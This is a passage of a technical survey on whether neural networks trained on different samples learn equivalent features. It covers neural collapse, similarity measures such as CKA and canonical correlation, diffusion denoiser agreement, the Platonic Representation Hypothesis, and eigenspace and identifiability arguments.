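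The weighted count of directions therefore rises with width while the Riemannian Dimension falls, so the difference must come from the logarithms. On average, each unit of the count contributes about 4.4 in the narrowest network and 2.7 in the widest. The logarithms depend on the eigenvalues, but also on the norms of the weights and the selected ε, which may differ between networks.

#### Effective ranks of zero

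The ResNet results are harder to interpret. To save memory, Li and Xu used a random projection that reduced each feature matrix to at most one eighth of its dimensions. An effective rank can't exceed that limit, and many of the reported ranks equal it (384 of 3,072, 2,048 of 16,384, and 8 of 64), so the true ranks may be higher. In the last feature layer, all six networks have the maximum rank of 8, so we can't tell from these results how compression there changes with depth.

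ResNet-110 has an effective rank of zero at four of the five depths listed, including the input. But the input features are the CIFAR-10 images, which are the same for all six networks, and their effective rank is at least 384 for ResNet-20. The difference must come from ε or the factors that multiply the Gram matrix, because feature learning cannot change the images.

Suppose first that those factors are valid, in a network without biases like those in the theorem. An effective rank of zero at the input means that

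L·M²·λ₁·‖W‖² < nε²/2,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the input Gram matrix. Now set the first layer's weights to zero, which makes every output zero. The squared change in the outputs, summed over the sample, is at most M²·λ₁·‖W‖², so it is below nε²/(2L). The trained network's root-mean-square output is therefore smaller than ε/√(2L). At this scale, the trained network is indistinguishable from one that always outputs zero.

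Such an ε makes the bound useless. If the loss equals 1 when the output is zero and 0 on every training example, it must fall from 1 to 0 within the length of the shortest training output, which is at most the root-mean-square length. Its sensitivity β is then at least √(2L)/ε, so the term βε alone exceeds 1. This ε is also outside the range of Li and Xu's condition, which only goes up to 1/β.

The other possibility is that ε is smaller and the product of spectral norms is a poor substitute for M. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard spread. Small weights then need not produce small outputs, so the product of a hundred norms below 1 can be nearly zero even though the network still amplifies changes. The ranks fit this explanation because they vanish first in the layers farthest from the output, where the product has the most factors. Li and Xu's tables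 list neither ε nor the products, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

### Neural collapse on training and test data

In the last two hidden layers of the MNIST networks, the effective rank is between 12 and 15 at every width, close to the number of digit classes. Such ranks would result from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described and named in 2020. In neural collapse, the last hidden layer maps all training examples of a class to almost the same point late in training. Ten classes then give ten points, so FFᵀ has at most ten eigenvalues that are not close to zero.

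Whether test features gather at the same points bears directly on subspace isomorphism. If the training features have no spread around their class means, any component of the test features outside the span of those means is leakage. Suppose that its mean square in some direction is s². In the last hidden layer M is 1, so the condition requires

ε ≥ s·R_W·√(2L/b).

With s = 0.01, R_W = 10, ten layers and b = 2, the condition can hold only for ε above 0.32. Only a smaller spread on new data lowers this limit, however strong the collapse on the training sample.

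Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, divided the average squared distance of features from their class mean by the variance among the class means, for both training and test data. They trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs to zero training error on five image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. The training ratio became very small in many cases, though not all. The test ratio never became negligible and stayed well above the training ratio.

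The ratio doesn't measure κ or b, because it sums over all directions, while the condition concerns the worst one. Hui and colleagues also measured test spread around the test features' own class means, so their measure would miss a shift of a whole class between training and test data. Still, a large excess of test spread must appear somewhere in the Gram matrices. It would raise κ̂ or b̂ at fine resolutions, but both could stay moderate at coarse ones.

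More training data moves the two ratios in opposite directions. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and stopped each run at the same very low training loss. With more images, the test features spread less around their means and the training features spread more. The same happened with a VGG network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Training and test features therefore became more alike as the sample grew, as expected if κ and b improve with n. Hui and colleagues expect the training spread to vanish at every sample size if training continues forever, so part of this result depends on when they stopped.

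Collapse on test data has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the features of each test example match the mean of its correct class. Hui and colleagues consider this unattainable, since it would have to hold even after training on ten examples and would allow the best possible classifier to be derived from the features. The weak version only requires the features to match the mean of some class, whether or not it is the correct one. They found a smaller spread under the weak version than under the strong one, but no collapse under either. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) concludes that test collapse depends entirely on the data and is not convincing enough for understanding generalisation.

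Weak collapse also shows that the feature test can miss wrong predictions. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that collapses its training set perfectly but sends test examples to the wrong class means. If the classes are equally common and each mean still receives a tenth of the test examples, the training and test Gram matrices of that layer are equal. The test then gives κ̂ = 1 and no leakage, even if every test prediction is wrong, because Gram matrices contain no labels. If Li and Xu's bound holds for such a network, the complexity of its layers must account for the large generalisation gap.

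*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) shows that test features can contract late in training. Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer network on MNIST from unusually large initial weights, which produces grokking, where test accuracy improves long after the network has fitted the training set. At first, the training examples of different classes were well separated, but the test examples were widely spread. By step 100,000, the training examples had collapsed to single points, the test examples had drawn closer together, and test accuracy was 88%. The spread of the test examples shrank but did not vanish, which is compatible with Hui and colleagues' result.

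Sakamoto and Sato also prove a bound on the difference between training and population within-class variance, after dividing the features by their largest possible length. The bound shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples per class. But it applies to the variance summed over all directions, so the relative error in a weak direction could still be large. The bound also contains a product of spectral norms divided by the actual size of the features, and this ratio can be very large in deep networks.

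*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, for some well-separated data distributions, a three-layer network can reach training collapse together with vanishing test error. The theorem assumes this separation, so it doesn't establish how test features behave on data such as CIFAR-10.

Training and test features can be compared more simply, one neuron at a time. *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022) records the range of each last-layer feature on both samples and averages the differences, counting negative ones as zero. Like Li and Xu's condition, this measure is one-sided. But it depends on extreme values and can miss a change in how neurons vary together. For example, two neurons can have the same ranges on both samples even if their activations are always equal on the training sample and often differ on the test sample.

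Nearly all of this evidence concerns the last hidden layer, but the condition covers every layer. In a small MNIST network with three hidden layers, Hui and colleagues found that the last layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer collapsed least. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) also found less collapse in the earlier layers of networks with six hidden layers. Both results come from training data alone. The early layers contribute most of the Riemannian Dimension in Li and Xu's MNIST networks, but the least is known about how their test features compare with their training features.

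## Whether networks trained on different samples learn the same features

All the tests so far involve one set of trained weights. To compare two networks trained on different samples, researchers run both on the same inputs and score how similar their feature matrices, F₁ and F₂, are. The best evidence that such networks agree comes from the outputs of image denoisers. For hidden layers, whether the networks appear to agree depends a good deal on which similarity score is used.

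### Four measures of similarity

A small example separates the measures. Over four inputs, let

a = (1, 1, −1, −1),  b = (1, −1, 1, −1),  c = (1, −1, −1, 1).

Each pattern sums to zero and is perpendicular to the other two. One network has two neurons with activations 2a and b, which are the rows of F₁. The other network's neurons have activations a and 2b, which are the rows of F₂. The two sets of features are linearly equivalent because F₂ = TF₁, where the matrix T halves the first neuron's activations and doubles the second's.

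In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), Wang, Hu and colleagues relax the exact subspace match between groups of neurons described earlier. A neuron passes if the distance from its activation vector to the other group's span is at most ε times the vector's length. Their algorithm starts with both whole layers and repeatedly removes the neurons that fail until none do. The score is the fraction of neurons left. F₁ and F₂ have the same span, so they score 1.

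Applying an invertible linear map to a layer's neurons leaves a perfect score unchanged but can change a partial one. If one network has neurons a and b and the other has a and c, the two a's match and the score is 1/2. If the first network instead has a + b and a − b, its span is the same, but neither neuron lies near the span of a and c, so the score is 0 for any ε below 0.7.

**Canonical correlation** finds one weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The result does not change under any invertible linear map of either layer, so F₁ and F₂ again score 1. However, a direction containing only a trace of noise counts as much as the strongest one. To address this, SVCCA, from Raghu and colleagues (2017), drops the weakest directions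 before computing the correlations, and a variant by Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the features.

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** Kornblith and colleagues proposed this measure in 2019. After subtracting each neuron's mean, its linear version is

CKA = ‖F₂F₁ᵀ‖² / ( ‖F₁F₁ᵀ‖ · ‖F₂F₂ᵀ‖ ).

In the example, F₂F₁ᵀ has two 8s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 128. The Gram matrices have diagonals (16, 4) and (4, 16), each with norm √272, so CKA is 128/272, or 0.47. Rotating a layer's features or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others, as T does, lowers it, so features that are perfectly linearly equivalent can have a low CKA.

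Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used model stitching, in which the lower layers of one network are joined to the upper layers of another through a simple trainable layer. They froze everything else and measured the loss in accuracy. If F₂ = TF₁, a linear stitching layer can apply T, and no accuracy is lost. However, stitching can also lose no accuracy when the features are not linearly related. In the earlier example of two redundant cues, one network learned a shape cue and the other a colour cue. No linear map turns one feature into the other, but the upper layers of the colour network require only the sign, which the shape cue also provides.

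### How width and small samples inflate scores

With only four inputs, even unrelated features can look similar. Shuffling the columns of F₂ pairs the first network's features for each input with the second network's features for some other input. The last column of the table shows the average score over all 24 shuffles.

| Measure | F₁ and a rotated copy | F₁ and F₂ | F₁ and shuffled F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
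| Subspace match | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The rotated copy's subspace match is 1 because rotating the neurons leaves their span unchanged. The CKA of the true pairing is slightly below the average for random pairings, so it alone would not be evidence of a relationship.

The problem grows with the number of neurons. For two layers of independent Gaussian noise, each with d neurons, CKA over n inputs averages about d/(n + d). That is 0.05 for 512 neurons and 10,000 inputs, but 0.8 for 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs. Canonical correlation is uninformative at that size because, once each layer has n − 1 linearly independent neurons, both spans contain every centred pattern over the inputs and all the correlations equal 1.

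In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify a second source of inflation in similarity scores. Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score is higher even when their representations are unrelated.

Their correction uses shuffling as a baseline. They shuffle the inputs of one network many times, recompute the score and take the 95th percentile τ of the results, with the observed score included among them. The calibrated score is

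max( (s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0 ),

where s is the observed score. A raw score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 becomes 0.2. If a study reports the highest score over layers, the same shuffle must apply to all layers, and τ must come from the highest score in each shuffle. In the four-input example, one shuffle in six gives a CKA of exactly 1, so no observed score could pass.

Passing this test shows only that the features are related. Two untrained networks may also pass, because both tend to give similar features to similar images. Gröger and colleagues point to a separate correction that uses regression to remove the effect of similarities among the inputs.

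### Changing only the random seed

Most early experiments kept the training data fixed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) matched neurons between networks one to one, one to several, and group to group. According to Wang, Hu and colleagues, some core features recurred across differently initialised networks, but some rarer ones did not.

Wang, Hu and colleagues applied subspace match to VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training five networks from different seeds in each experiment. The score was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in those of deep networks. Layers near the input or output sometimes scored higher. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the networks' shared input images and output labels, because very few small groups of neurons matched even in those layers.

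The result still stands for this measure, but the measure is strict. With ε = 0.3, a neuron counts only if the other network's span captures at least 91% of its squared length, and removing a neuron shrinks the span available to the rest. The paper leaves open whether the networks differ or the measure is wrong. A year later, Kornblith and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. For networks trained from different seeds, CKA usually identified which layers corresponded, while methods based on canonical correlation mostly failed. Bansal and colleagues also found that good networks of the same architecture could be stitched together with little loss, even when one had learned from labels and the other without them. Gröger and colleagues' baseline has since put raw CKA values in doubt, especially where width or depth varies. Stitching is limited in another way, because it detects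 only what the upper layers use.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio trained groups of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some with the true labels and some with random ones. Networks that generalised converged to more similar features than networks that memorised, mainly in the later layers. Width cannot explain this difference, because the networks compared were equally wide. Wider networks also converged to more similar features than narrow ones, but this result needs a check against a shuffled baseline, because width alone can raise the similarity score. The networks within each group saw the same images, so the experiment measures how much features depend on the seed but does not test how much they depend on the sample.

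Agreement across architectures appears to be limited to a one-dimensional subspace. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks*, compared classifiers, autoencoders and self-supervised networks trained on the same dataset. For each network they took the top left singular vector, which is the single pattern over examples that accounts for most of the features. The cosine between these vectors was close to 1 for any two trained networks. In a ResNet-50, the top direction explained more than half of the squared length of the features and the second explained less than 10%. They found no consistent agreement beyond the first direction.

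### Denoisers trained on disjoint subsets

The clearest experiments that vary the training data use diffusion models. These models generate an image by starting from pure noise and repeatedly applying a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image x from a noisy image y. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of x given y.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping subsets of it. The subsets ranged from 1 to 100,000 images. The researchers then started both models in each pair from the same noise image and compared the images they generated.

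With up to 100 training images, each model reproduced pictures from its own subset, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either subset, and the denoising error was essentially the same on training and test images at every noise level. Comparing the two models' outputs is a stronger test than comparing training and test errors, because two denoisers could have equal average errors and still disagree on individual images.

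Later work has reproduced the transition and shown that no single sample size marks it. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) repeated the experiment with another type of diffusion model and found that the outputs converged by 10,000 to 100,000 images. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found agreement with far fewer. They trained two models on disjoint subsets of 2,048 CelebA faces. Early in training, the models generated nearly identical images. They diverged only once they began to memorise, so the number of images two networks need to agree depends on how long they train.

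Models trained on different samples can agree and still be wrong. Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish between variance, the dependence of the learned function on the training sample, and bias, its remaining distance from the best function. Two denoisers with no variance and a large bias would learn the same wrong function. Kadkhodaie and colleagues take the visual quality of the generated faces as a sign of low bias, but note that it does not guarantee low bias.

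#### What a linear denoiser already achieves

A shuffled baseline would be too easy for these experiments, because faces resemble each other. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, supply a harder one. If the denoiser has to be linear, the best choice is

D(y) = μ + C(C + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ),

where μ and C are the mean and covariance matrix of the training images and σ² is the variance of the noise. Along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, this formula multiplies the deviation from the mean by λ/(λ + σ²). At σ² = 1, it keeps 99% of the deviation if λ is 100 and 1% if λ is 0.01. Nothing else about the images matters, so two subsets with nearly the same mean and covariance produce nearly the same denoiser.

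Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan trained a convolutional and a transformer denoiser on each of two disjoint sets of 30,000 faces. All four networks and the linear formula generated similar images from the same noise. When they instead split the data so that the two halves differed in mean or variance along one principal component, networks trained on the different halves agreed much less. Much of the agreement across disjoint subsets therefore comes from statistics that a linear model can learn.

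The deep networks disagreed with each other much more than the linear theory predicts. The theory was better at predicting which starting noises lead to more disagreement. For networks trained on 30,000 face images at 64 by 64 pixels, the predicted and observed disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.33 across 1,000 starting noises.

The agreement was also uneven across directions. In experiments with 300 to 30,000 images per subset, models largely reproduced training images when trained on 1,000 or fewer, and stopped doing so at about 3,000. As the subsets grew further, the difference between the two models shrank mainly along the strongest principal components of the images, and stayed the same or increased along the middle and weak ones. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's linear theory predicts this order, with fine detail needing more data than overall shape. The images are therefore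 "nearly identical" more in their coarse structure than in their detail.

#### Agreement without the main latent factor

An overall similarity score can even miss the most important direction. Maillard and Goldt (2026) prove this in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* for linear models of Gaussian data in d dimensions. The data have variance 1 in every direction except one, where a latent factor raises it to 1 + β. Two models each estimate the covariance from their own n samples and generate outputs from the same noise.

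Maillard and Goldt track two quantities as n and d grow together. The convergence overlap q is the average cosine between the two models' outputs, and the subspace overlap Q is the cosine between their estimates of the leading direction. Without regularisation, q is the square of the average of √λ over the eigenvalues λ of the sample covariance. One special direction among d makes no difference to that average. Q is zero until n/d reaches 1/β², and above this threshold it is

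Q = (β²n/d − 1) / (β(1 + βn/d)).

The formulas give the following values:

| β | n | q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4d | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8d | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 4 | d/4 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

In the first row, the two models produce almost the same outputs, but their estimates of the leading direction are unrelated. In the last row, both models are already finding the latent factor, although their outputs still differ widely.

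Q has to be modified for real images. Their variance is concentrated in low frequencies, which any two models find easily, so the unmodified Q is high even for small samples. Maillard and Goldt therefore transform the images into frequencies, put all frequencies on the same scale and compare the leading directions of the resulting correlation matrices. The modified Q rises sharply at a certain sample size, both for linear models of CelebA and for images from trained diffusion networks, including those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues.

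As a control, Maillard and Goldt randomised the phases of the frequencies in each CelebA image, which destroys the correlations between frequencies but keeps the spectrum. For linear models, the modified overlap stayed near zero while q was unaffected, so a high q alone can't show whether this structure is present.

### Hidden layers

The denoiser experiments compare outputs, and networks with identical outputs can have different hidden features, as in the earlier example of the rotated linear network. A direct test would train classifiers on disjoint halves of a dataset and compute a calibrated similarity score at each hidden layer. As a baseline, it would also compare pairs of networks trained on the same data that differ only in the seed. If the pairs trained on different data were at least as similar as the baseline pairs, the choice of sample would have added nothing to the variation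 between runs.

*Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether networks trained on different samples learn the same features, but it varies the view and keeps the underlying objects the same. JEPA is a training method in which a network predicts the features of a hidden part of its input from the visible part. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained two such networks separately, for example on photographs of the same toys from angles 160 degrees apart. To test whether the networks' features were linearly equivalent across paired views, they fitted a matrix T that maps one network's features to the other's. On image pairs left out of the fit, T explained 89% of the variance in the second network's features.

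The 89% should be compared with a baseline. When they shuffled the pixels of the images, which destroys all shapes but preserves some information, such as overall brightness, a linear map still explained 62%. Treating 62% as the zero point, as in the calibration above, would reduce 89% to 72%, which is still substantial agreement.

The evidence that JEPA is special is weaker. Networks trained to reconstruct hidden pixels reached 88%, and a second table in *Social-JEPA* gives 99% for MoCo v3, a contrastive method, on the same toys. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. One table gives 87% for JEPA on ImageNet and the other gives 49%, and the second table lists the same four ImageNet scores for two competing methods.

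The theoretical argument doesn't show that the relation must be linear either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that if an encoder f and a predictor p achieve zero loss, then so do Af and ApA⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A. But the same calculation works for any invertible function h in place of A, linear or not, as long as the predictor is flexible enough to represent the result, so two networks with zero loss could differ by a nonlinear map.

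### Shared subspaces of weights

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, make a broader claim about weights. They collected many trained models of one architecture, subtracted the average weights and found the few directions in each layer that account for most of the remaining variation. They then replaced each model's weights with their projection onto these shared directions and measured how well the model still performed.

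In a test with about 500 vision transformers, projecting the weights onto a 16-dimensional subspace preserved most of the accuracy. It fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for models in the collection, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for five other models that were not used to find the subspace. For 500 sets of small weight updates to one language model, projecting onto the directions outside the subspace instead gave much worse results, so the choice of subspace matters.

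Many of these models are adaptations of the same pretrained network, which could explain their shared directions. Nine ResNet-50 classifiers, each trained from scratch on a different dataset, provide more relevant evidence about separate training runs. With a shared subspace, average accuracy was 77.9% on tasks outside those used to find it, compared with 81.0% for the original models. Kaushik and colleagues consider this collection poorly suited to estimating a subspace because it is so small. They also state that their theory does not prove universality. It gives conditions for estimating a shared subspace accurately, but whether a low-dimensional one exists has to be tested empirically.

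Networks whose weights lie in exactly the same subspace can still learn features that are not equivalent, because their weights can be different points in that subspace. In the two-cue example, each network has one neuron, with weights (1, 0) for shape or (0, 1) for colour. Both weight vectors lie in the same plane, but the features are not linearly equivalent. Conversely, equivalent features do not imply a shared weight subspace, because reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its weight matrices but leaves its features linearly equivalent to the old ones.

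### Do large models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they were trained on different data and tasks. Part of their evidence was that, as models improve, the features vision models give to images become more similar to the features language models give to the matching captions.

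Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 image–caption pairs, with 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. Some layers had eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. With so many neurons per input, raw CKA is high even for noise. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the apparent upward trend disappeared.

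The correlation between a neighbour-based measure and ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. For each input, this measure counts how many of the ten nearest other inputs in one model's feature space are also among the ten nearest in the other's. The expected overlap for unrelated features is 10/1,023, about 1%, whatever the width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

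*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, whereas the neighbour measure is local and uses only identities. The paper adds a global measure that uses only identities. This measure is the fraction of links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. It also generally rose with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with the neighbour measure across the 204 combinations was 0.97.

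They then asked for agreement on distances as well. A shared link now counts for

exp( −|ln(D₁/D₂)| / t ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and t sets the tolerance. For lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score to 83%, 35% and 6%. Some decline is inevitable, since the weights can only shrink. The more informative result is that the upward trend with model size also flattened. On distances, then, both papers find weak convergence.

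The case for global convergence is weaker because the spanning tree is largely local. The tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and each such link can serve at most two inputs, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links are nearest-neighbour links. A high correlation between the tree score and the neighbour score is therefore expected. You and colleagues acknowledge that other global structures may behave differently.

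Agreement on neighbours is also different from linear equivalence. In the four-input example, an invertible matrix maps one set of features exactly onto the other, yet none of the inputs keeps its nearest neighbour. The first input's nearest neighbour, for instance, is the second input under F₁ and the third under F₂. Conversely, a smooth nonlinear distortion can preserve nearly all neighbours even when no linear map relates the original features to the distorted ones. Features with the same neighbours can also have different spectra. For example, multiplying all features by 10 keeps every neighbour but multiplies every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix by 100.

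## Why different samples can lead to equivalent features

Two independent samples share only the population they are drawn from. If networks trained on them learn equivalent features, then either training depends on the sample only through quantities that both samples estimate well, or the features depend little on the data. The proposed mechanisms rely on different quantities, including a covariance matrix, an average over many neurons and the network's output distribution. Most of the proofs cover only simplified networks.

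### Stable eigenspaces

Suppose a network learns features that span the same subspace as the leading eigenvectors of a population matrix Σ, such as the covariance matrix of the inputs. A linear autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its inputs, learns such features. Each network estimates this subspace from its own sample, so two networks learn nearly equivalent features if sampling error rotates each estimate only slightly.

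Let v be the leading eigenvector of Σ, with eigenvalue λ₁, and let λ₂ be the next eigenvalue. The sample gives a matrix Σ̂ = Σ + E with leading eigenvector v̂. Both vectors have length 1, θ is the angle between them, and ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error E. Since v̂ maximises the quadratic form of Σ̂, v̂ᵀΣ̂v̂ is at least vᵀΣ̂v. Substituting Σ + E for Σ̂ gives

vᵀΣv − v̂ᵀΣv̂ ≤ v̂ᵀEv̂ − vᵀEv.

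The left side is at least (λ₁ − λ₂)·sin²θ, because v̂ has a squared component of sin²θ perpendicular to v, where Σ contributes at most λ₂ per unit. The right side equals (v̂ − v)ᵀE(v̂ + v). These two vectors have lengths 2·sin(θ/2) and 2·cos(θ/2), whose product is 2·sin θ, so the right side is at most 2‖E‖·sin θ. Dividing by sin θ leaves

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λ₁ − λ₂).

This is the simplest case of the Davis–Kahan theorem, in the form given in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014). The denominator in this form contains only the gap between population eigenvalues, whereas the usual version mixes population and sample eigenvalues. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states the same inequality for the span of the d leading eigenvectors, where θ is the largest angle between the two spans and the gap is λ_d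 − λ_{d+1}.

With a covariance error of 0.3 and a gap of 3, the sine is at most 0.2, so the angle is at most about 11.5 degrees. If two samples each have this error, the sine of the largest angle between their subspaces is at most 0.4. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the sine equals the norm of the difference between the two projectors. With a gap of 0.1, the bound is 6, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1.

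When eigenvalues are nearly equal, the leading direction can vary greatly between samples. If Σ has eigenvalues 1.05 and 0.95, one sample might give 1.15 and 0.85 along the same two directions, and another might give 0.95 and 1.05. Each eigenvalue is off by only 0.1, but the two samples' leading directions are perpendicular.

Li and Xu's condition doesn't need a gap. If the resolution is 1 on the same scale, only the second direction is active in the second sample. The population value in that direction is 0.95, below the sample's 1.05. Outside the active subspace the population value is 1.05, so the condition holds with κ = 1 and b = 1.05, even though the sample's active subspace is perpendicular to the population's. Subspace isomorphism can therefore hold between samples whose leading directions are perpendicular.

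The Davis–Kahan theorem is harder to apply to hidden layers because no single Σ exists before training. Each network's feature covariance depends on its trained weights, and the two networks' neurons have no common coordinates. The argument works best where the relevant matrix comes directly from the inputs.

### Agreement without an eigenvalue gap

The linear denoiser described earlier is such a case, and it avoids the gap problem. Its factor λ/(λ + σ²) is almost the same for directions with nearly equal eigenvalues, so mixing up two such directions barely changes the denoiser.

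Wang and colleagues calculate what a finite sample does to this denoiser when the number of examples n and the dimension are both large. On average over samples, it behaves like the population's denoiser at a higher noise variance ν, which solves

ν = σ² + (ν/n) · Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + ν).

For example, suppose 500 directions have variance 1, with n = 1,000 and σ² = 0.1. Then ν is about 0.17, and the denoiser keeps about 85% of each component, while the best linear denoiser would keep 91%. Samples of this size tend to produce the same excess shrinkage, so two denoisers trained on different samples can agree partly because they share this error.

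Along the kth eigenvector, the variance of the remaining disagreement between samples is proportional to λₖ/(λₖ + ν)², which is largest when λₖ equals ν. The variance is smaller for much stronger directions because they are easy to estimate, and for much weaker ones because the denoiser suppresses them in every sample. It also shrinks roughly like 1/n once n is large.

This is only part of the explanation for deep denoisers. Wang and colleagues found that images closer to the linear prediction were more consistent across splits of the data, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

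### Averages over many neurons

A wide layer can have predictable features because it averages over many random neurons. For a layer of p neurons with weight vectors wⱼ, define the kernel

k(x, x′) = (1/p) · Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x′).

F has one column per input, so the kernel's values on a set of inputs are the entries of FᵀF/p. If the weights are independent random draws, the law of large numbers makes the kernel approach a fixed function as p grows. For ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian weights and an input x of length 1, k(x, x) has mean 0.5 and standard deviation about 1.12/√p. The standard deviation is about 10% of the mean with 512 neurons and 3.5% with 4,096.

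If two layers of equal width have exactly the same kernel, their features differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they are linearly equivalent. At initialisation, this agreement does not depend on the data. In the neural tangent kernel limit, training does not change the kernel. Networks trained on different samples then have equivalent features because neither network has learned features from its sample, although their outputs still depend on their samples.

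In other infinite-width limits, training changes the features. The kernel in these limits does not depend on the random seed, but it still depends on the training sample. It can become a function of the population alone only as the sample size n grows.

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, prove a result of this kind for a two-layer network after one large gradient step. The inputs are Gaussian vectors of dimension d, and the label depends on a single direction w*, as y = g(x·w*). The step uses n₀ examples and a learning rate proportional to d. If n₀ grows slightly faster than d, the first-layer weights approach

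W₀ + u·w*ᵀ,

where W₀ contains the initial weights. The vector u depends on the initial output weights, the learning rate, the activation function and g, but not on which examples the sample contains. Two networks trained on different samples therefore learn the same direction w*. They still have different random weights W₀ if their seeds differ.

With fewer examples, the learned direction follows the sample average of y·x, which contains noise. If the label is close to a multiple of x·w*, the cosine between the directions from two independent samples is about

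1/(1 + d/n₀).

This gives 0.5 for n₀ = d and 0.99 for n₀ = 100d.

Dandi and colleagues then fit the output weights on fresh data, letting the width, dimension and number of fresh examples grow in fixed proportion. The feature covariance matrix remains random in this limit, but they derive a deterministic description that gives its spectrum and the test error. Features learned from different samples and seeds are therefore spectrally equivalent, meaning that their covariance matrices have nearly the same spectrum even where individual entries differ.

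The proof covers one gradient step on the first layer and requires an odd activation function, which excludes ReLU. Training for many steps on the same examples would make the weights depend on the sample in ways the analysis doesn't cover.

### Networks with identical outputs

Identifiability theory starts from the outputs instead of the training procedure. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that assign label y the probability

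p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ over y′ of exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Here f(x) is the last hidden layer's feature vector, which has M entries, and g(y) is the output layer's weight vector for label y. Ordinary classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens (pieces of text).

Suppose that two networks give the same probabilities for every input. For any labels a and b, the logarithms of the ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x) must then be equal:

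(g₁(a) − g₁(b))·f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))·f₂(x).

The denominators have cancelled. Now choose M pairs of labels, and put the differences of weight vectors into the columns of two matrices G₁ and G₂. The M equations become G₁ᵀf₁(x) = G₂ᵀf₂(x). If both matrices are invertible,

f₂(x) = (G₂ᵀ)⁻¹G₁ᵀ f₁(x).

The matrix in front of f₁(x) is the same for every x, so the features are linearly equivalent. The argument doesn't involve seeds or training samples, so it also applies to networks trained on different samples if both have learned exactly the same conditional probabilities.

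The two-cue example doesn't contradict this theorem, which requires the two networks to assign the same probabilities. Both networks chose the right label on every input, but their probabilities differed because one network's confidence varied with shape and the other's with colour.

Invertibility requires at least M + 1 labels for M features. A ten-class network with 512 features has at most nine independent differences between its output weight vectors. Equal outputs then determine at most nine combinations of the 512 features, up to a linear map, and leave the rest undetermined. GPT-2 has about 50,000 output tokens and far fewer features, so it can meet the requirement.

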